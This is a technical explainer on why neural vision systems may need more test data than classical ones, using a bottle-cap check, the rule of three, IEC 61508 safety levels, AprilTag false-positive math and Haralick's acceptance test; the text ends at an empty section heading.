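# Why neural vision systems need more test data than classical machine vision

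## The two kinds of vision system and what a test can show

Machine vision is the automatic analysis of camera images, for jobs such as measuring a machined part, reading a barcode or finding a pedestrian in the road. In classical machine vision, engineers write the rules. They decide which edges, brightness thresholds or templates matter, and the software applies those rules to every image. For a neural vision system, they collect example images with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network (a long chain of weighted sums, often with millions of adjustable weights) until its outputs match those answers. No engineer writes the resulting rules, which are encoded somewhere in the weights.

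MVTec sells both kinds of software, and its guide *Classical Machine Vision vs. Deep Learning* recommends classical methods for well-defined tasks under stable conditions and neural networks for variable objects, complex textures and unknown defects. Many engineers would add that a neural network needs far more testing before anyone should rely on it. In *Is deep learning the solution to all computer vision problems?*, Bier (2019) estimated that a network usually needs many thousands of labelled images for training and many thousands more for evaluation, covering the full range of cases the system has to handle. The view that neural networks need far more testing is partly right, and a very simple task can show which part.

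### Checking a bottle cap in two ways

Suppose a bottling line puts white caps on bottles and a camera photographs each bottle against a dark screen. The classical check averages the brightness of the pixels in a fixed rectangle where the cap should be, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the average is above 120, the bottle passes. Otherwise, an air jet pushes it off the line. With a new lamp, the average is 200 when a cap is present and 60 when the rectangle shows only the empty space above a bare bottle neck.

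An engineer can work out on paper when this check will fail. As the lamp fades, every reading falls in proportion, so a cap's reading drops to 120 once the lamp has lost 40% of its light, and the line starts rejecting good bottles. If a bottle arrives off-centre, the rectangle takes in some of the dark screen, and the reading drops to 120 when 57% of the rectangle misses the cap. A dimmer lamp reduces this tolerance. With the lamp at 70% of its original brightness, a cap reads 140 and the screen 42, so the reading drops to 120 when only 20% of the rectangle misses the cap. The more serious error, passing a bottle with no cap, requires the empty space to read twice as bright as it should, which stray sunlight might cause.

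Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way a system can go wrong, with its own cause. Lamp brightness and bottle position are failure axes, measurable conditions along which errors become more frequent. An engineer who knows them can set operating bounds, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Here the bounds might be a lamp at 70% or more of its original output and a cap that fills at least 85% of the rectangle. With both at their limits, a cap still reads about 125, and a cheap light sensor can stop the line if the lamp drops below 70%.

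To build the neural check, workers photograph thousands of bottles, label each picture as showing a good or bad cap, and train a network on them. The network then scores each new picture, and the line rejects bottles that score below a cut-off. It can learn to reject crooked or cracked caps, which hardly change the average brightness of a rectangle. But nobody can read a figure like 40% from the network's weights. The network may respond to the outline of the cap, the shadow beneath it, or something incidental about the day the workers photographed the bad bottles. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives the example of a model that detects ships by the presence of water. To find out where the network fails as the lamp fades, someone has to dim the lamp, take pictures and count the errors.

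In *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) traces the difference to the specification. Engineers write down what a conventional safety system must do, and reviewers can check the code against that, whereas a trained system's specification is implicit in its training data.

Classical vision systems can also be hard to predict. Before neural networks dominated the field, Thacker, Clark and colleagues (2008) reported in *Performance characterization in computer vision* a frequent complaint that designers of vision algorithms could not reliably predict how their algorithms would respond to new problems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, takes a similar view of safety electronics. Its basic guide to the subject (IEC, 2004) called it "impossible in practice to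 fully determine every failure mode" of a complex system. The guide separately defined "low complexity" systems, in which every component has well-defined failure modes and engineers can completely determine what happens under a fault. Its example is a limit switch that cuts the power to a motor. The brightness threshold comes close to that class, but a classical system with twenty interacting filters and templates does not.

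### The rule of three

To measure how often either check errs, engineers need a test set: images with known answers, which they keep out of development. The quantity they want to estimate is the error rate, the fraction of images in real use on which the system is wrong. Goldman and Tsotsos define its counterpart, accuracy, as an average over the target population, meaning all the images the system could meet. In terms of errors, give each of the N images a value e of 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

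p = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

Images that occur more often can carry more weight, so the single number p covers both the new lamp and the failing lamp in proportion to how often each occurs.

Once installed, both bottle checks are deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer. Chance enters only through which image comes next. A randomly drawn image gets a right answer with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all get right answers with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Taking 5% as the conventional limit of plausibility, the largest error rate still compatible with a clean run satisfies

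(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent random tests show no error, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits the rule to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). According to Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the approximation is good for n above 30, and even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact answer of 14%. Eypasch was writing for surgeons who reported keyhole operations with no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. Depending on the series, those results were compatible with a true injury rate of 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

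The bound is a worst case rather than a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that after 100 clean trials the true risk may well be close to zero, although a 3% risk would still produce 100 clean trials one time in twenty. They propose 2/(5n) as the single best estimate, or 0.4% for 100 trials.

A good system may also fail a test run that allows no errors. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would get through 3,000 tests without an error only about 74% of the time. About one time in four, its makers would fail to show that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, even though the true rate is ten times lower than that. Acceptance tests that allow some errors, like the one Haralick worked out for inspection machines, reduce that risk but require more images.

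### How many tests the safety levels would take

The IEC has set numerical targets for equipment that protects people. Its standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, with SIL 4 the strictest. One example in the IEC guide is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the blade must stop within one second, and this function must meet SIL 2.

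Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, sets out the two scales. The first gives the probability of a dangerous failure each time the function has to act, and is for functions that have to act less than once a year on average. The second gives dangerous failures per hour, and is for functions in more frequent or continuous use. Each level covers a tenfold range. The table below lists the upper limit of each range beside the number of error-free tests that would rule out the same figure.

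| Error rate to rule out | Error-free tests, by the rule of three | Exact number | SIL with this upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 299 | SIL 2, per demand |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,995 | SIL 3, per demand |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,956 | SIL 4, per demand |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 299,572 | SIL 1, per hour |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2,995,731 | SIL 2, per hour |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 29,957,322 | SIL 3, per hour |
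| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 299,573,226 | SIL 4, per hour |

(SIL 1 per demand has a limit of 1 in 10, which 30 clean tests would rule out.)

Where the limit is per hour, testing is counted in hours of operation rather than images. Three hundred thousand hours is 34 years, and 300 million hours is about 34,000 years. The limits per image are far tighter. At ten bottles a second, with every wrong answer counted as a dangerous failure, SIL 1 would allow about one error in 3.6 billion bottles. For comparison, Goldman and Tsotsos put the error rate of the best classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, at around 1 in 100, even with five guesses per picture.

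Engineers usually calculate SIL figures instead of testing whole systems. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example of a system that closes valves when pressure in a plant rises too high. The inputs are failure rates for the sensors, electronics and valves, the time between inspections, the repair time, and the share of faults that would disable duplicate parts together. The result is about 1.3 failures per 1,000 demands, which reduces risk by a factor of 777. More realistic allowances for shared faults, and for inspections that miss some faults, cut the factor to 295. Establishing the first figure by the rule of three would take about 2,300 demands without a failure. A function of this type faces less than one real demand a year, so that would take more than two millennia in service. Engineers can calculate the figure instead because they know how sensors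 and valves fail.

That calculation covers only random hardware failures, and Lundteigen warns that such measures leave out some kinds of failure. If a camera in perfect order reports glare as a cap, no hardware has failed. In Fowler's terms, the safety function has operated but been ineffective in particular circumstances. The SIL column is therefore a scale for comparison, and a vision system does not qualify for SIL 3 by getting 3,000 images right.

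A neural vision system cannot currently earn a SIL in the usual way because, as Lundteigen notes, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit artificial intelligence. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft third edition would allow some classes of AI software, one of them only if it meets additional requirements from a separate specification. That edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

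### Three assumptions

The rule of three is derived under conditions that are easy to forget because the formula, 3/n, doesn't show them. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists them as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. For a vision system, they amount to three assumptions about the tests, the sample and the system.

The tests must be independent. A thousand video frames of one bottle count for little more than one test, because whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause one in the rest.

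The sample must be representative, meaning that each condition appears in it in the same proportion as in real use. If workers collect all their test images on a bright morning with a new lamp, 3/n bounds the error rate only for those conditions. One argument that no test set can be large enough is based on biased samples like this.

The system must not change. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, which discusses the same model for safety software, treats the probability of failure as constant over the product's service life. A retrained network is a new system, so its count of clean tests restarts at zero. The same is strictly true of a classical check after an engineer moves the threshold from 120 to 115. But the engineer can calculate how that changes every margin, while retraining may shift all the weights at once.

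### Average error and error in each condition

The claim that neural vision systems need more test data combines two claims. One is that estimating the average error rate from a random sample takes more tests for a neural system. This is false, because the calculation does not depend on how the system works. If a system makes no errors on 3,000 randomly drawn bottles, its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, whether it uses a threshold or a neural network.

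This equality holds as long as the tests are the only evidence. Winkler and colleagues show how much prior knowledge can change the result, using the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray images that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three bounds the risk at 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts out 95% sure that the new one is at most five times as risky gets a bound of 0.11%. An engineer who has calculated the margins of a threshold has similar knowledge, and could fairly claim a tighter bound from the same 3,000 bottles. The knowledge has to be real, though, because when Winkler and colleagues used priors meant to express no knowledge, they got bounds anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior.

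An average can also be nearly worthless. Suppose one bottle in 1,000 lacks a cap. A broken check that passes every bottle then has an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. To show that a check misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the capless bottles takes 300 capless bottles, and at ten bottles a second the line needs more than eight hours to produce them by accident. (Workers can, of course, take 300 caps off by hand.)

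So the other claim, about assurance in each condition, matters more. The definition of safety integrity that Fowler quotes from the standard requires satisfactory performance "under all the stated conditions". The rule of three applies within each condition as it does overall, but only the tests run in that condition count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, applies the rule this way to age and gender groups. If 30 of the 3,000 bottles were tested under a failing lamp without an error, the error rate under that lamp could still be as high as about 10%. Five lamp levels, five bottle positions and four cap suppliers make 100 combinations, and bounding the error rate at 1 in 1,000 in each takes 300,000 images. For 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold at once, the number rises to about 760,000.

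The threshold check can avoid nearly all of this. Its reading for a cap falls steadily as the lamp dims and as the bottle drifts, so the worst case within the operating limits is the dimmest light combined with the largest drift. Three hundred tests without an error under those conditions bound the rate of wrongly rejected caps at 1 in 100 there, and therefore everywhere within the limits. For the network, the same 300 tests establish nothing about other conditions unless we also know something about how its errors vary. It might work at 70% of full light and fail at 85%, and the rule gives no bound for an untested condition because n is zero there.

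Classical systems usually supply more of that knowledge, but it can be incomplete, and neural networks can supply some too. White foam on a bare bottle neck could push the reading past 120, and the engineer's calculation won't guard against that if the engineer never thought of foam. Conversely, someone who has carefully measured how a network's errors grow as the light fades knows something about the light levels between those measured. The ten cases that follow test this second claim. What matters in each is how much the engineers knew about how errors vary and how much testing that knowledge saved them.

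## AprilTag markers: an error rate calculated from the design

An AprilTag is a printed black-and-white square that a camera can find and identify. It resembles a coarse QR code but carries only an identity number, so its cells can be larger and software can read it from further away. The software also calculates the tag's position and orientation from its four corners and printed size. Engineers have used AprilTags to help a humanoid robot locate objects, and biologists have used them to track individual ants.

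A tag detector can report a tag that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is. Engineers can calculate the false positive rate from the design before taking any pictures, but they have to measure the miss rate.

A tag's error rate can be calculated from its design because the tag carries a digital code. ARToolkit, an early marker system, compared the picture inside each square (such as a letter A) with a database of known pictures. In *ARTag, a Fiducial Marker System Using Digital Techniques* (2005), Fiala replaced the pictures with strings of bits and promised "very low and numerically quantifiable error rates". Olson's *AprilTag* (2011) introduced a stronger code and open-source software.

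### How the detector works

Olson's detector processes an image in five steps.

1. It blurs the image slightly to suppress noise, then computes the gradient at every pixel: how steeply the brightness changes there, and in which direction.
2. It groups neighbouring pixels with similar gradients and fits a straight line segment to each group. Two groups merge only if the combined group is about as uniform as each was alone.
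3. It searches for four segments that enclose a dark area, each starting close to where the last one ended. Any such shape is a candidate, called a quad. "Close" is generous (twice the length of the line plus five pixels), so the detector can find a tag with gaps in its border.
4. From the corners of the quad, it computes how perspective has distorted the square, and so where each cell of the tag should appear in the image. It reads each cell as black or white, using a threshold halfway between the expected brightness of black and of white at that point. The tag's own border supplies both figures, so a shadow across half the tag does little harm.
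5. It compares the resulting string of bits with a list of valid codes. If the nearest valid code differs in no more than k bits, the detector reports that tag. The user chooses k.

The first three steps let through many shapes that are not tags, such as light switches, reflections and single cells of a real tag. Olson relied on the last step to reject them.

A program builds the list of valid codes in advance. It goes through possible bit strings one by one and keeps a string only if it differs from every code already on the list in at least d bits, however the tag is rotated. The name of a code family gives the number of bits and the minimum difference, so 36h10 has 36 bits and d = 10. A 36h10 tag with four misread bits is still closer to its own code than to any other, so the detector can correct up to four errors.

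### The chance of a false match

Suppose a quad is really a light switch, and its n bits come out at random, like coin tosses. There are 2^n equally likely patterns. The number that differ from a given valid code in exactly i bits is C(n, i), the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The detector accepts every pattern within k bits of a valid code. As long as k is at most (d − 1)/2, no pattern is that close to two codes at once, so for a list of M codes the probability of a false match is

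P = M × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2^n

The 36h10 family uses 2,221 of the 2^36 (about 68.7 billion) possible bit patterns. With no correction (k = 0), the probability of a false match is 2,221 / 68.7 billion, or about 3 in 100 million. With up to four bits corrected (k = 4), the sum in brackets is 1 + 36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,712, and the probability rises to 0.22%. Correcting up to four misread bits therefore makes false matches almost 67,000 times as likely.

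Olson's paper gives 0.074% for the four-bit case, not 0.22%. That figure and the rest of its column fit a list of 767 codes, so Olson may have used a different version of the list. The formula also ignores rotation. Wang and Olson explain in *AprilTag 2* that the decoder tries each bit pattern in all four rotations, which gives a random pattern four chances to match. Correcting for this raises the four-bit rate from 0.22% to about 0.86%. A reader can find and fix such mistakes with a calculator, but would need the network and its test images to check a neural network's published error rate.

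### Checking the formula on photographs

The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that the cells are random, like coin tosses. Real scenes contain windows, stripes and plain dark rectangles, so a tag made entirely of black cells would often be detected by mistake. Olson therefore ran the decoder on 180,829 photographs from LabelMe, a public collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. None of them contains an AprilTag, so every detection is a false positive.

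Olson's remedy was to exclude simple patterns from the list of codes, measuring a pattern's complexity by the number of rectangles needed to draw it. For example, black-white-black stripes need two, because a white rectangle can be drawn on top of a large black one. Olson generated ten versions of a 25-bit family, with minimum complexities from 1 to 10, and compared their false positives on the photographs. The false positive rate fell as the minimum complexity rose, and at minimums of 9 and 10 it was lower than the formula predicts for random bits.

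Later tests applied the formula to other codes. Wang and Olson ran both the original detector and a redesigned one on 421,049 LabelMe images, using the 36h11 family of 587 codes. In *Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson tested two new families, one of them circular, on 207,920 images. *STag* (2017) includes a count for ArUco, a rival system of square markers, on a different set of indoor photographs. The table compares these counts with the formula as printed, without the factor of four.

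| Codes | Bits corrected | Predicted false positives | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36h11, original detector | up to 2 | 291 | 145 | Wang and Olson |
| 36h11, redesigned detector | up to 2 | 78 | 6 | Wang and Olson |
| 41h12 | exactly 2 | 3.4 | 4 | Krogius and colleagues |
| 41h12 | exactly 3 | 44.3 | 44 | Krogius and colleagues |
| 21h7, circular | exactly 0 | 102 | 85 | Krogius and colleagues |
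| 21h7, circular | exactly 3 | 136,034 | 165,862 | Krogius and colleagues |
| ArUco, 25 bits, 1,000 codes | up to 2 | 3,087 | 1,821 | *STag* |

The predictions range from about 3 to 136,034, and apart from the redesigned detector, every count is within a factor of about two of its prediction. Some of that agreement is luck, because including the factor of four for rotations makes all the AprilTag predictions too high, by between 3 and 52 times. Overestimating false positives is the safe error, and it probably happens here because the designers removed simple codes. The number of false positives also depends on how designers measure simplicity. Krogius and colleagues tried three measures, and the worst gave the circular family 320,174 false positives at three bits, nearly twice as many as the one they adopted.

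Olson and the later researchers used their hundreds of thousands of photographs mainly to check one assumption, that real scenes match the codes no more often than random bits do. Once they had checked it, the formula gave usable rates for codes that nobody had tested. To establish a rate of 3 in 100 million by the rule of three, they would have needed about 93 million quads without a single false match. The original detector found about 121 quads per photograph, so they would have needed more than 750,000 photographs for one list of codes at one setting, even if quads from the same photograph counted as independent. The assumption still has to be checked on scenes like those where the tags will be used, because a warehouse full of printed grids might produce tag-like patterns more often than LabelMe's street scenes and kitchens.

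FIRST, which runs a school robotics competition, planned to put 36h11 tags on its 2023 playing field but switched to 16h5, whose larger cells a camera can read from further away. O'Connor (2022), in *2023 Approved Devices, Rules Preview, and Vision Target Update*, warned teams to expect more false detections and advised them to correct one bit or none. The 16h5 family has 30 codes, so if the software corrects two bits, the formula gives a false match for 6.3% of random quads, 11,000 times the rate for 36h11. With no correction the rate is 0.046%, still 80 times that of 36h11 with two bits corrected. After the season, O'Connor (2023), in *Technology Updates*, reported that teams had often found the data too noisy to benefit from the extra range. FIRST went back to 36h11 for 2024 to "substantially reduce false positives". *2D AprilTag Tuning / Tracking*, a guide to the PhotonVision software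 that such teams use, now recommends correcting no bits for 16h5 and at most three for 36h11.

However, the formula gives a rate per quad, and detectors differ in how many quads they pass to the decoder. *TopoTag* (Yu, Hu and Dai, 2019) reports 49,321 false positives from 16h5 tags on 207,883 LabelMe images, about one for every four images. A 16-bit ArUco family produced only 146, even though its 250 codes give it a higher calculated rate per quad at the same level of correction. Presumably ArUco's detector rejected far more shapes before trying to read them.

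### Distance and viewing angle

No comparable formula gives the rate of misses, so Olson measured how it changed with the tag's angle and distance. A ray-tracing program produced 400×400-pixel images of a tag at known positions. In one series, the tag stayed at a fixed distance and turned away from the camera, and detection became less reliable as the angle grew. In the other, the tag faced the camera and moved away. The detector worked reliably out to 50 m, while ARToolkitPlus, an older system, found fewer than half the tags at about 25 m.

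These sweeps measure operating bounds, and we can use geometry to extend them to other cameras. A tag of width w at distance z appears about f × w/z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels, so a tag twice as wide should work at twice the distance. Turning the tag by an angle φ multiplies its apparent width by cos φ, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0.17 at 80 degrees.

Olson warned that real cameras would do worse than the simulation because of noise, uneven lighting and lens distortion. Wang and Olson then photographed a mosaic of 16.7 cm tags at distances from 0.6 m to 7 m, checking each distance with a laser measure. The redesigned detector found tags over the whole range, while the original's detection rate fell quickly. Krogius and colleagues used only 160 photographs per tag family to compare detectors: ten tags at eight distances, each face-on and at 45 degrees. So few photographs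 can be informative because engineers have good reason to expect detection to get steadily worse as a tag gets smaller in the image. Precise work may need more. *Analysis and Improvements in AprilTag Based State Estimation*, a study of tags as position sensors, describes Olson's distance results as too limited for a complete model of the sensor's errors.

For *BlobBoards*, the most recent large comparison, Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) mounted 30 markers of each type on a panel and photographed it from 1, 2 and 3 m, turning it in steps of 10 degrees until it was edge-on. The third version of AprilTag found 74% of the visible markers overall and 69% of the smallest, which were 4 cm wide. In 124 cases it found the right tag but got its orientation wrong by more than 10 degrees, an error that neither the false positive formula nor the detection rate covers. Of these cases, 94 were at 3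 m. The well-known cause is that a small square tilted towards the camera looks almost the same from far away as one tilted the other way.

### Blur, glare and covered borders

A marker's tolerance for motion blur is easy to convert into a maximum camera speed. *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026), which tests markers for drone landing pads, reports a 100% detection rate for standard ArUco markers in simulated blur of up to 10% of the marker's width. For a 16 cm marker, that is 1.6 cm of movement while the shutter is open, so a camera with a 10-millisecond exposure could move sideways at up to 1.6 m per second. Designs with smaller markers nested inside them tolerated less blur. The Fractal marker's detection rate dropped rapidly beyond 4%, while the paper's own design stayed at 100% up to 6%.

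Glare is harder to quantify because its effect depends on where it falls. Wang and Olson note that glare or a shadow touching the edge of a tag can shift the line the detector fits there, and therefore the tag's estimated position. To reduce glare, FIRST printed its tags on matte vinyl.

Covering part of the border is far more damaging. When Pritts and colleagues masked 10% of each marker, always across the border, AprilTag's detection rate fell from 74% to 11%, and with 20% masked it detected none. In an earlier test by Yu and colleagues, every square marker failed with 10% covered. The original detector had a permissive rule for joining lines that was meant to handle such gaps, but Wang and Olson gave up that ability in the redesign because most users were already rejecting tags with misread bits, and searching for broken borders took time and produced more false positives. An engineer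 can predict the result from the design, because the detector needs a complete border to find a quad and must find a quad before it can use the error-correcting code.

Tags also fail when they are bent, because their edges are no longer straight. *Spacecraft Fiducial Marker for Autonomous Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2026) reports a 100% detection rate for AprilTags on a flat spacecraft mock-up. The rate was lower on a curved mock-up, and at 80 degrees all three types of marker tested failed.

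### Neural marker detectors

Neural networks often do better in these conditions. *DeepFormableTag* (2022) describes a pair of neural networks, one that designs coloured markers and one that reads them. The pair detected 99.8% of markers in video with rapid camera movement, compared with 76% for AprilTag, and 93% of bent markers, compared with 44%. In *YoloTag* (2024), a neural detector tracked a drone's flight path more accurately than AprilTag in most tests. Pritts and colleagues designed BlobBoards, which are random patterns of dots that software recognises partly with a neural network. The software still found 69% of the boards when half of each was covered.

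AprilTag's false positive rate can be calculated from its design, but a neural system's has to be measured. The flat-surface test in *DeepFormableTag* used 73 photographs per system. AprilTag, ArUco and the paper's network reading its own markers all had a false positive rate of zero. The same kind of network, trained to read ArUco markers, had a rate of 5.75%. E2ETag, an earlier neural system, reached 86%, which the paper attributes partly to a layout unlike the one in its training images and partly to having several markers in view. By the rule of three, zero false positives in 73 photographs shows only that fewer than about 4% of such photographs would produce one, and for the network this is the only evidence.

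*About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) trains a general-purpose object detector to find ArUco markers and accepts detections whose confidence score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but increases misses, much as lowering k does for AprilTag. For AprilTag, an engineer can calculate from the design that going from k = 2 to k = 3 with 36h11 tags multiplies the predicted false positive rate by 11.7. To find out how the neural detector's error rates differ between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, the engineer has to test both on labelled images.

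Pritts and colleagues report no mistaken identities among 1,346 detected BlobBoards. That bounds the error rate at about 0.2% if the detections are independent, but independence is doubtful because each photograph contained up to 30 boards. Every photograph contained all the boards on the software's list, so the test could not measure how often the software would report a board that was absent.

The two approaches can be combined. *DeepFormableTag* suggests adding an error-detecting code to its markers, like those in AprilTag and ArUco. The network would find and read the marker, and the system would check the bits against a fixed list of valid codes. The false positive formula would apply to this check only if the bits the network read from non-markers matched the list no more often than random bits would. Someone would have to test that on photographs, as Olson did, and again after each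 retraining.

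## Haralick's acceptance test for inspection machines

Olson could examine AprilTag's list of codes and its decoding rule, and so could calculate how often a detector would report a tag that was not there. A factory that buys an inspection machine can rarely do this, because the supplier may keep the software secret, or the software may combine too many steps for anyone to work out its error rate. The buyer can only run parts through the machine and count its mistakes. In *Performance Assessment of Near-Perfect Machines*, Haralick (1989) calculated how many parts this takes. If the machine is allowed one mistake in 1,000 parts, a reasonable test needs about 10,000. As with the rule of three, this number is the same whether the machine uses hand-written rules or a neural network.

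### The buyer's question

Suppose a bottling company orders a machine that may reject at most 1 in 1,000 good bottles. Haralick calls this required rate f₀. The buyer runs N good bottles through the machine and counts K false alarms. (The same method works for missed defects, but then all N bottles have to be defective.)

Haralick showed that the obvious rule, accepting the machine if K/N is no higher than f₀, is weak when errors are rare. With a required rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 tests, a machine passes if it makes one error or none, but the probability that a machine that passes meets the requirement is only 0.45. With 100,000 tests and up to ten errors, the probability is 0.83.

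These probabilities depend on what the buyer believed before the test. Haralick used a flat prior, under which the true error rate f is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some upper limit, such as ten times f₀. After k errors in N tests, the probability that the machine meets the requirement is then approximately

P(f ≤ f₀ | k errors) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!], with λ = N × f₀

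Here λ is the expected number of errors from a machine exactly at the limit, and the formula gives the chance that such a machine would make more than k errors. If that chance is close to 1, the machine under test, which made k errors, is almost certainly better than a machine at the limit.

### Balancing buyer and seller

The buyer's risk is that an accepted machine misses the requirement, P(f > f₀ | K ≤ K*), where K* is the largest number of errors the test allows. The seller's risk is that a good machine fails the test, P(K > K* | f ≤ f₀). Lowering K* protects the buyer, and raising it protects the seller. Haralick's compromise makes the two risks equal. By Bayes' rule, this happens when a machine is as likely to pass the test as to meet the requirement:

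P(K ≤ K*) = P(f ≤ f₀)

If the prior is flat from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is simply f₀. Every error count from 0 to N is then equally likely, so the left-hand side is (K* + 1)/(N + 1). For large N, this gives

K* = N × f₀ − 1

If the required error rate is 1 in 1,000, a machine passes when it makes nine or fewer errors in 10,000 tests. The table shows the results for this limit and others.

| Errors allowed in 10,000 tests | Accepted machines that miss the requirement | Good machines that fail the test | Chance that a machine with exactly this many errors meets the requirement |
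|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.01% | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 50% | 97% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 32% | 87% |
| 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 54% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 42% |
| 12 | 26% | 3.2% | 21% |

With a limit of nine errors, both risks are 12.5%, so a machine that passes meets the requirement with probability 0.875. But that is an average over all passing results, from zero errors to nine. A machine with no errors almost certainly meets the requirement, while the probability for one with exactly nine is only 0.54. Haralick blurred this distinction when he repeated the example in *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* (1992), giving a probability of about 85% for any machine with nine or fewer errors. A buyer who wants 95% confidence in a particular machine should accept no more than four errors, but half of all good machines would then fail the test.

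The buyer's risk depends very little on the upper limit of the flat prior. A limit of ten times f₀ implies that nine machines in ten miss the requirement, but lowering it to twice f₀ changes the risk only from 12.49% to 12.42%. The assumption that the prior is flat matters more. A machine with a true rate of 1.2 in 1,000 passes the test about 24% of the time, and if all of a supplier's machines had that rate, every accepted machine would miss the requirement.

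The probability that a passing machine meets the requirement rises slowly with the number of tests, from 0.82 with 5,000 tests to 0.91 with 20,000 and 0.94 with 40,000. An error-free run of 3,000 tests would give the buyer 95% confidence, but on Haralick's assumptions 68% of good machines would make at least one error in that run. Most of the tests beyond 3,000 therefore protect the seller from having a good machine rejected.

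### How many writers for 10,000 characters

Like the rule of three, Haralick's calculation assumes independent tests. But 10,000 bottles go by in 17 minutes, and their caps may all come from a single delivery. If those caps are slightly grey, the errors will cluster.

Researchers in handwriting recognition faced the same problem. *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) recommends testing a recogniser that misreads about 1% of characters on at least 10,000 independent characters, for example 100 from each of 100 writers. The true error rate is then at most 1.25 times the measured one, with 95% confidence. The test can also distinguish two recognisers whose error rates differ by 30%, such as 1.0% and 1.3%.

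The number comes from a formula in Guyon, Haralick and colleagues (1997), in *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research*. If the true error rate is p, the measured rate over n independent characters has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 95% confidence, it falls no more than 1.65 standard deviations below p. Setting that shortfall equal to a fraction β of p gives

n = (1.65/β)² × (1 − p)/p

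For p = 1% and β = 0.2, n is about 6,700, below the recommended 10,000. (The chapter gives β = 0.05, but that value would require about 108,000 characters.) If the measured rate is at least 0.8p, then p is at most 1.25 times the measured rate.

But characters by the same person are not independent. Someone who writes a 7 that looks like a 1 will do it again. Let ρ be the correlation between errors on two characters by the same writer: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the recogniser gets all of a writer's characters right or all of them wrong. For m characters by one writer, the variance of the number of errors is the sum of m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). That makes it 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent characters. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the same proof for repeated answers from a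 language model. Dividing by it gives the effective number of tests:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The next table applies the formula to two illustrative values of ρ.

| Test set | Characters | Effective number, ρ = 0.005 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 writers, 1,000 characters each | 10,000 | 1,668 | 196 |
| 100 writers, 100 characters each | 10,000 | 6,689 | 1,681 |
| 1,000 writers, 10 characters each | 10,000 | 9,569 | 6,897 |
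| 100 writers, 1,000 characters each | 100,000 | 16,681 | 1,963 |

So 100 characters from each of 100 writers count as 10,000 tests only if ρ is almost zero. The last row shows the minimum wanted by a group of handwriting experts who had donated samples to UNIPEN, a shared collection of nearly five million characters. They asked for ten times as many test characters as the theory required. If ρ is 0.005, the extra characters more than double the effective number of tests. If ρ is 0.05, they add only 17%, and the effective number can't exceed 2,000 however much more the same 100 people write.

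Correlations in real tests vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests how well language models recommend industrial repairs, derives many questions from each maintenance rule and reports a correlation of about 0.9 within a rule. Its roughly 5,000 questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of language models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject and finds a median correlation of only 0.001 within a subject. Even that correlation nearly doubles the number of questions needed. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides formulas for estimating the required number from a small pilot test. A factory could use this approach to find out how much its own bottles vary from shift to shift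 before it commits to testing 10,000.

More writers help only if they resemble the people whose writing the system will read. For a competition between more than 20 recognition algorithms, the US standards institute NIST supplied over 300,000 training characters written by 2,100 Census Bureau employees, who were told to keep their characters from touching. The test characters came from high school students, whose writing was sloppier, and most systems did significantly worse on those characters. The CEDAR collection instead took its characters from envelopes passing through a post office, and the people who wrote them did not know that anyone would study their writing.

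### Error as a function of conditions

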